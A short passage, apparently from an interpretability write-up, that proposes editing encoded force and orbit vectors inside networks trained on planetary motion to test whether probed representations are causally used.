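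Researchers could also edit the encoded force, using the kind of edit described in the previous section. In the short-context network, adding a small vector d to the encoded force should move the next predicted position by about 0.04d. If the prediction does not move, the probe has found a force that the network does not use. In the long-context network, researchers would instead rotate the encoded vector A without changing the planet's direction from the sun. The predicted path should then bend towards the rotated ellipse.
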